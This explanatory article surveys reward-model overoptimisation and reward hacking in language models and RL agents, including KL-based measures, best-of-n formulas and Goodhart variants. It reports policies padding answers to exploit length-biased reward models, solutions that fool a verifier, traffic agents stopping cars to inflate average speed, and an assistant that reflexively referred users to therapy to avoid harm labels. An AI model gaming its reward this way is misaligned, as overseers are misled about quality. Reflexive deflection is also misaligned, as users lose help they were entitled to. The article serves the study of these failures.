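# How reward hacking grows with optimisation: training length, model size and best-of-n selection

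## How a model is optimised against an imperfect reward

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gains reward in ways that do not serve its developers' goal. Developers want language models to give helpful and accurate answers, but they have no program that computes helpfulness, so they train the model against a score they can compute, such as the output of another model fitted to human judgements, the result of a unit test, or a grade against written criteria. This score, called the proxy reward, agrees fairly well with the intended standard on ordinary outputs, and a language model trained to raise it usually improves at first. With more training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and since 2020 they have measured when it begins and how it depends on the length of training, the size of the models and the data on which the score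 is based.

The policy is the language model being optimised. The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. It comes from human ratings or, because those are expensive, from a larger reward model that stands in for them. "Gold" is a convention because, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* notes, even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about.

### From comparisons to a reward model

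A reward model is a model that gives an output a score, and most reward models start from pairwise comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with posts from Reddit. They showed hired labellers a post with two summaries, asked which summary was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. For the reward model they took a language model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number, r. Training then minimises, over all comparisons, the average of

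loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The quantity σ(difference) is the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Two outputs with equal scores get a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If one output leads by 2 points, the estimate is 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose that output and 2.13 if they chose the other. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers set it by hand. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

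The labels are noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The procedure also doesn't separate the reasons for a labeller's choice from features that merely correlate with it, so any feature that predicts the choices affects the score. Answer length predicts them well because a longer answer often covers more. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by having people make small edits that improved a summary. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, a separate group of human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

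That seemingly mild bias matters because the next step searches for outputs with high scores, and length is about the easiest thing for a language model to change.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each score with the one predicted by a second network, the value function. If the score is higher than predicted, PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens (word fragments), and otherwise lowers it. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for any single update to move the policy far.

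Many laboratories now use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*). GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the value function with the group mean.

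Clipping limits each update but not the distance that a policy covers over thousands of them. For that, developers often add a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy, π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning and β the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β in reward. The penalty had two purposes: it discouraged the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it kept outputs close to those on which the reward model had trained. The optimum of this objective has a simple form. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large β therefore leaves the starting policy nearly intact, and as β shrinks, probability piles up on the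 answers with the very highest scores. Setting β to zero removes the restraint altogether, and some of the experiments on overoptimisation do exactly that.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the length bias through this process. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long-form answers and human preferences between them, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against that reward model with PPO, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained within bins, compared with 27% and 53% on two other datasets. Tripling β held the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but lost more than 40%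 of the gain in reward.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since longer answers can carry more information. Alternatively, the simulated judges, which were themselves language models, may have had the same bias towards length, a possibility the researchers raise.

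The problem persists in larger, more recent models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes generative reward models (language models acting as judges) that scored longer outputs higher regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Checks before training often failed to prevent this bias from affecting the run, so the developers monitored output length throughout and recalibrated the judge whenever length rose without better results. Li and colleagues found excess length even when a program, rather than a reward model, checked the answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 using 12,885 tokens per answer, while one trained with rewards scaled down for length scored 44.0 using 8,760. They attribute this excess to inefficient reasoning, because long chains of thought slightly raise the chance of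 a correct answer, and reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases involving a reward model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection needs no training of the policy. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the reward model favours length, the chosen output will tend to be one of the longer ones.

Best-of-n selection requires n generations for every answer, but it can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that for its WebGPT question-answering system, choosing the best of 64 outputs worked better than training by reinforcement learning. The method also suits experiments because it has no learning rates to tune and depends only on how the reward ranks the outputs, so rescaling the reward has no effect if the ranking stays the same. It is especially useful for theory because the amount of optimisation can be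 calculated with a formula.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem long before machine learning did. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government leans on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms behind it:

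- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better among answers of ordinary length and worse at ten times that length.
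- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together because of something else, and acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers run long, but padding an answer does not inform anyone.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure.

The length example fits three of the four kinds, and in practice the kinds often occur together. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard, which let them describe the effect with formulas. They judged the language models of the time too weak for the adversarial kind.

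### Measuring how much optimisation has taken place

A curve of reward against optimisation needs a horizontal axis. Training steps will not do, because a step means something different at every learning rate and best-of-n has no steps. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

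The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on outputs that are rare under π₀.

KL divergence can measure optimisation because it grows as outputs are selected more strictly. If someone draws outputs from the starting policy until one lands in a chosen set, and keeps that one, the KL divergence from the starting policy is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability. Selecting from the top 1% of outputs therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and each further nat divides the set's probability by e ≈ 2.7. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance.

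KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without adding optimisation, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while raising KL only a little. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average proxy reward as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, though it gives clean curves within a single method.

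For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Assume that no two outputs have the same score and that no single output has more than a negligible probability. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below it. For one random draw, u is uniform. The highest of n draws lies below a value t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ, so the rank of the kept output has density n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 everywhere. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is therefore n·u^(n−1), and averaging its logarithm over the kept outputs gives

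KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

The average of log u under this density is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1, which is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is almost 1 nat less than log n when n is large. It would equal log n if best-of-n sampled only from the top 1/n of outputs, but the best of n draws sometimes falls outside that slice.

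For years researchers treated the formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, selection can produce the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula's value, however, grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which holds when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. This is usually true of paragraph-length answers but not of one-word answers. Ties in the reward can also cap the divergence. If the reward is pass or fail, 10% of outputs pass and ties are broken at random, the divergence can never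 exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL in nats | d = √KL | Average rank of the kept output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

When n is large, the formula is close to log n − 1, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds just over 4 nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far, so it suits light optimisation, and going much further requires training the model.

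### Shortfall, plateau and decline

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the whole class of failures as optimisation taken to the point where more of it is "ineffective or harmful". Ineffective and harmful are different results, and people also report a third, milder one as Goodhart's law. Suppose a policy's proxy reward has risen from 0 to 2, on a scale where the gold reward should have risen by the same amount.

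In a shortfall, the gold reward has also risen, but only to 1. Regressional Goodhart alone is enough to produce this gap. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward comes with an average of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. With equal variances, that is half a point at any level of the proxy. The proxy therefore overstates the gain, but more optimisation always increases the gold reward on average.

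In a plateau, the gold reward has reached 1 and stays there. The answers already contain everything the reader needs, and the added paragraphs raise the proxy reward without making the answers better or worse. Further training wastes computation but does no other harm.

In a decline, the gold reward reached 1 and has since dropped to 0.5, because the padding now buries the answer. This is the only case that counts as overoptimisation in the strict sense, and the only one in which it would have been better to keep an earlier version of the policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a related distinction between weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. In its simple model, the proxy is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. Errors with a heavier power-law tail than the goal produce the strong form,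 in which the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

The proxy-gold gap, the proxy reward minus the gold reward, widens in all three cases, so a widening gap does not establish that a policy has got worse. The proxy curve does not distinguish the cases either. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text on training from human feedback, describes the usual pattern: the run looks healthy because training reward is still climbing, while other evaluations peak and then fall. Experimenters have to measure the gold reward at many points and optimise far enough to tell the cases apart. For example, a best-of-n experiment that stops at 16 samples can show a harmless shortfall where 1,000 samples would have shown a decline.

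## First measurements, 2020 to early 2022

Before 2020 the evidence for reward hacking consisted mostly of individual cases. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, list several from game-playing agents. One agent learned to bat the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders ran away from the seekers forever, because nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. Such cases show that a reward was flawed, but not how much optimisation it took to find the flaw or whether less optimisation would have been useful.

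*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a KL penalty, which guards against reward hacking but does not measure it.

### People judge more and less optimised summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimisation in models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used PPO to train a range of policies against one reward model, an earlier version of the one behind their main results, and varied only the strength β of the KL penalty. Three of the policies, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting policy, so halving the penalty increased the divergence fivefold. The most extreme policy reached 250 nats.

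Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation raised the share of comparisons that the policy won, but with more optimisation that share fell below the reward model's prediction and then dropped. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model was anti-correlated with human preferences. This is a decline in the strict sense, with the gold reward supplied by people rather than a second model.

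The experiment covers one task and one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show where the peak lies in general. Where it lies doesn't depend only on distance from the starting policy. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, was 18 nats from its starting point, and people still preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. That later reward model was trained on a larger set of comparisons, including thousands between summaries from policies that Stiennon and colleagues had optimised against its predecessor.

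A second experiment compared the reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of their reward models. This may be because ROUGE predicted labellers' choices less well. It matched those choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised baseline, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models matched 62% of choices on the latter summaries. A proxy is therefore less accurate on the outputs that optimisation produces than on ordinary outputs.

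### Searching many solutions to one problem

A gold reward is easier to obtain in mathematics, since a program can check the final number. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 grade-school problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve, and kept about 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter language model on the rest, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these marks to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems they used best-of-n, with the verifier's score as the proxy reward and the correctness of the final answer as the gold reward.

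With 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem, or 5.0 nats by the best-of-n formula, and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

The fall in accuracy means that the solutions the verifier ranked highest were right less often than those ranked slightly lower. If the verifier had only stopped being able to tell good solutions apart, accuracy would have levelled off. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand contains a mistake that the verifier scores above every correct solution. The same verifier would then choose such a mistake in about 10% of searches over 100 attempts and 96% of searches over 3,200.

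Cobbe and colleagues also chose the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions. Using the top three to five worked best with 100 solutions, and using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Voting probably helps because correct solutions reach the same number, while wrong ones reach many different numbers. It also weakens the selection: a random pick from the top 30 of 3,200 would be about 4.7 nats from the starting policy, compared with 7.1 for the single highest scorer.

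The figure of 400 is specific to this verifier and dataset. The verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem, so the larger searches went beyond its training conditions. Its training labels were also imperfect, because some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Selection against reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a single reward model for both reinforcement learning, the method behind the summarisation curve, and selection, the method behind the mathematics curve. The system, based on GPT-3, answered questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through a text browser and quoting what it found. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted the reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers.

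At the largest model size, people preferred the best of 64 answers to an answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred an answer from the policy trained with PPO to the imitation model's 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, selection gained 0.75 points and reinforcement learning gained 0.32. Combining the two gained little over selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations, some of them unrelated to overoptimisation. Making 64 attempts uses more computation and lets the system visit many more websites and judge the results in hindsight. It also needs no tuning, whereas a better-tuned PPO run might have done better. They also suggest that the reward model may have been harder to exploit by selection than by PPO, because most of its training comparisons involved answers from the imitation model or from best-of-n. The experiment doesn't separate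 these causes. It also compares only end points, so it doesn't show whether the PPO policy had passed its peak or never reached it.

To study how performance changed with data, model size and n, Nakano and colleagues replaced human judges with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well, but they vouch for it only when the policy has not been optimised by reinforcement learning. This limitation matters because reinforcement learning is the method that can optimise a policy furthest.

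### Two reward models drift apart

In April 2022, Anthropic's researchers used a similar substitute to study reinforcement learning itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used about 140,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the more harmful of two replies. The researchers split the data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained the policy against the first, the train model, and used the second, the test model, only to score it. They repeated this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

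The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model's average score was higher, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of one half of the data that the other half didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

This design can miss errors that both reward models share. If crowdworkers in both halves like long answers, both models will favour length, and the two scores can rise together while the answers get worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failures may be correlated. A gap between the scores is good evidence of overfitting to the train model, but it does not by itself show that quality has fallen, and the absence of a gap does little to rule out reward hacking.

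### Reward and the square root of KL

In the same training runs, Bai and colleagues found that reward plotted against the square root of the KL divergence was close to a straight line for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The lines were roughly parallel for policies of different sizes trained and evaluated with the same reward models.

Their explanation applies to small changes of the policy. Suppose training shifts the probability of each output y by a small amount δ(y). The average reward then changes by

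Σ r(y) · δ(y),

which doubles if every shift doubles. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no shift, so its slope there is zero as well and its expansion begins with a squared term:

KL ≈ ½ Σ δ(y)² / π₀(y).

The KL divergence quadruples when every shift doubles, while the gain in reward only doubles, so the gain is proportional to √KL. This holds only if the starting policy is not already at the peak of the reward, which is a safe assumption when nobody has yet optimised the policy for that reward.

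The slope of the line has a simple form for the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β). If s is the standard deviation of the reward among the starting policy's outputs, small changes give a gain of about s²/β and a divergence of about s²/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

gain in reward ≈ √2 · s · √KL.

With s = 1, a KL divergence of 4 nats from the starting policy raises the proxy reward by about 2.8 points. If the starting scores are normally distributed, the formula is exact at any distance. In this special case, the line is also an upper limit on the reward for a given KL, as Bai and colleagues had guessed it might be.

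They made further conjectures based on the straight line. Best-of-n produces a similar curve, so reinforcement learning in this range may mostly make good outputs more frequent among those the starting policy could already produce. If so, a departure from the line might indicate new skills. And if the lines are reliably parallel, a developer could estimate a large policy's final reward by training a small one and measuring how well the large one does before training.

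These results all concern the proxy reward. The line shows how much KL divergence a higher score requires, but not whether people would think the answers had improved.

### What people made of the trained assistant

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to snapshots of their policies from different points in training. At every turn, a worker saw replies from two snapshots and chose one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points. The policies improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

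Part of this gap came from how the researchers measured it. The predictions were for single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas in the human test the competing snapshots wrote every reply. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Measuring proxy and gold reward on different prompts can therefore make a change of prompts look like overoptimisation.

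The rest of the gap is consistent with their measurements of the reward model's accuracy. The reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between replies from their initial models, 70% of those gathered with best-of-n, and 67% of those gathered with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them.

An earlier Anthropic policy recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had labelled harmful replies, and referring the user elsewhere was an easy way to avoid that label. The policy's harmlessness score had risen into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score remained well inside the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. They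 partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

### When the agent becomes more capable

These studies mostly varied how hard a policy was optimised. In January 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt instead examined what happens with a flawed reward when the agent becomes more capable. They used simulated control problems, where they could compute the true reward exactly, and neural networks that were tiny compared with language models.

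Their four environments were a traffic simulator in which the agent drives some of the cars, a simulated epidemic in which it tightens or loosens social distancing rules, the Atari game Riverraid, and a medical simulator in which it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, covering three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy gives the right considerations the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the goal, such as speed in place of travel time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area.

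The main experiment trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Does true reward fall as the network grows? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
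| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | – |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

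In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly.

Pan and colleagues checked three other forms of capability, each in a single environment:

- *Training time.* In Riverraid, with the proxy that underweights smooth movement, both rewards rose together at first. With further training the proxy reward kept rising and the true reward fell.
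- *Action resolution.* In the traffic simulator they rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
- *Observation noise.* In the epidemic they raised the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy reward barely changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

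The Riverraid result shows that the number of failed proxies depends on what one varies. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks didn't exploit it, but agents trained for longer did. If that case counts, six of the nine proxies failed along at least one dimension. But the tests of action resolution and observation noise found lower true reward without higher proxy reward, which is weaker evidence that capable agents trade true reward for proxy reward.

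Some of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both the load on intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the proxy omits the political damage of imposing restrictions before the public sees many sick people. In the insulin simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues base the true reward on expense, as it would matter to a patient who cannot easily afford insulin. A patient with good insurance might prefer the proxy. The larger networks' behaviour in the traffic cases is harder to defend in this way.

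### A phase transition in traffic

In one task, cars on a ramp need to join a highway, and the agent controls a few of the cars. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars then kept up their speed, and because they greatly outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

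As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and all have a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars move at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 move at 30 metres per second and arrive after 33 seconds. The average speed is then 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 metres per second, which is higher than 25. The average commute is also shorter at first, but it grows while the ramp car waits, and passes 40 seconds after just under three minutes. The wait can lengthen the average commute without limit, even though the stopped car can lower the average speed only by the speed it has lost.

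Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, in which the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour at some threshold of capability, and the proxy reward rises rapidly while the true reward drops. The jump makes sense here because strategies between the two work poorly. A car that merges very slowly blocks other cars and lowers the average speed, so an agent cannot get from polite merging to permanent stopping by small improvements. If the harmful behaviour instead grew gradually with network size, a developer who tested a few sizes could see the trend and stop.

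The researchers gave no numerical criterion for how fast a drop has to be to count as a jump. They also tested a limited number of network sizes, so a very steep slope between two neighbouring sizes would look the same as a jump. The change in behaviour is better evidence, since merging and refusing to merge are plainly different policies.

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were well correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again at the peak of the proxy reward, using 30 runs of each policy. It was lower for the trained policies but mostly still high. Among the environments tested, only the merging problem with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

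Since extrapolation can miss a jump, they also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked, and flagged the new policy when the two differed too much. Such detectors are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector, based on the average difference between actions, scored 89% on a traffic problem and 45% on the epidemic. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88% on the epidemic and 57% on a different traffic problem. No detector they reported was reliable on every task. Distance from a trusted policy, like KL divergence, measures how much behaviour has changed, and a large change can be an improvement.

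Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as models grew, a prediction that researchers have since tested on language models.

### Why there was no formula by mid-2022

By mid-2022, researchers had measured several curves that rose and then fell with optimisation, but nobody could calculate where a new one would peak. The straight line that Bai and colleagues found described the proxy reward, which developers could already measure. No comparable equation existed for the gold reward, so a developer who doubled the size of a reward model or the number of comparisons used to train it could not calculate how much more optimisation was possible before the gold reward fell.

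The obstacle was the price of human judgement. Bai and colleagues call tests with crowdworkers "slow and expensive", and Nakano and colleagues call human evaluations "noisy and expensive". Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 comparisons, so a curve with ten points takes 6,250. Measuring how the curve changes across, say, seven reward model sizes and five amounts of data would take 35 curves and almost 220,000 comparisons, more than three times the entire dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Fitting a formula also requires precise measurements around the peak, where neighbouring policies differ least.

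Mathematical answers could be checked without human judges, but summaries and conversations still needed them. The first formulas for how reward hacking grows with optimisation came in October 2022, when Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold-standard reward model.

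## The 2022 scaling laws: the experiment and its formulas

The gold model that Gao and colleagues used in place of human judges was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had built it earlier in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept it fixed throughout the experiment. Because it could score any number of answers at little cost, they could measure dozens of curves and look for a formula that fit them all.

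### A reward model in place of people

The experiment has four steps.

1. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human-written demonstrations. This was the starting policy.
2. They had the policy write pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions and scored every answer with the gold model. The answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they set aside 10% for validation.
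3. They trained proxy reward models of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000 comparisons.
4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, either by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold score of the resulting answers at many points along the way. The gold score had no influence on the optimisation.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" set the KL penalty to zero in all its reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested the penalty. It also excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance and they didn't follow the trend of the others. The formulas therefore describe proxies that have learned something about the gold reward.

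For best-of-n, the obvious way to measure a curve is to repeat the whole selection many times at every value of n, which would take an enormous number of samples. OpenAI describes a cheaper method. Draw N answers to a prompt once and sort them by proxy reward, from rank 1 (worst) to rank N (best). If someone picks n of these answers at random, the answer at rank k wins when it is among them and the other n − 1 all come from the k − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

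C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights estimates the gold reward of best-of-n. With three answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer has a weight of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the worst one 0. A single batch of answers thus yields the whole curve from n = 1 up to N.

### Putting the scores on one scale

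A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The proxies needed a further correction because of how the labels were made. Suppose the gold scores of two answers differ by 0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with those scores would choose the better answer 55% of the time, but the synthetic labels always mark that answer as the winner. A proxy trained on such labels learns score differences that are too large, because the labels don't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the proxy's implied probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on the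 validation data. After this rescaling, subtracting the gold reward from the proxy reward gives a meaningful gap.

They made these adjustments after the experiments. Rescaling can't affect best-of-n, and they expected it to have little or no effect on reinforcement learning, because the algorithm that updates the weights is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

### What the gold model leaves out

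In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao distinguished three ways training from human feedback can go wrong. The reward model may be less accurate on new outputs than on its training data, it may fail to fit the training data, and the data may not reflect what people actually want. The experiment covers the first two but not the third, because the gold scores are correct by definition. The researchers thought the third problem might well account for most of the difficulty.

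The final 2023 version of the paper adds that the design gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This is likely because the two models share an architecture and much of their training. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, the policy can exploit this without lowering the gold reward. The synthetic labels are also less noisy than human labels, because the gold model's labels are always consistent.

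One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| Samples drawn (n) | Gist of the selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
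| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as n grows, because a larger search replaces its best answer only with a higher-scoring one. The gold reward goes up and down, and forms a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. The experiment therefore counts choosing the pothole over the sponge as an improvement, though most people would call it a mistake.

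### Two formulas

The gold reward depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

R(d) = d (a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d (a − b·log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, so R(0) = 0. The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted to each curve. They differ between the two methods and change with the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

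Dividing both sides by d leaves the average gain in gold reward per unit of d on the left and the bracket on the right. For best-of-n, this average starts at a and falls by b with each unit of d, so a plot of R/d against d is a downward-sloping straight line.

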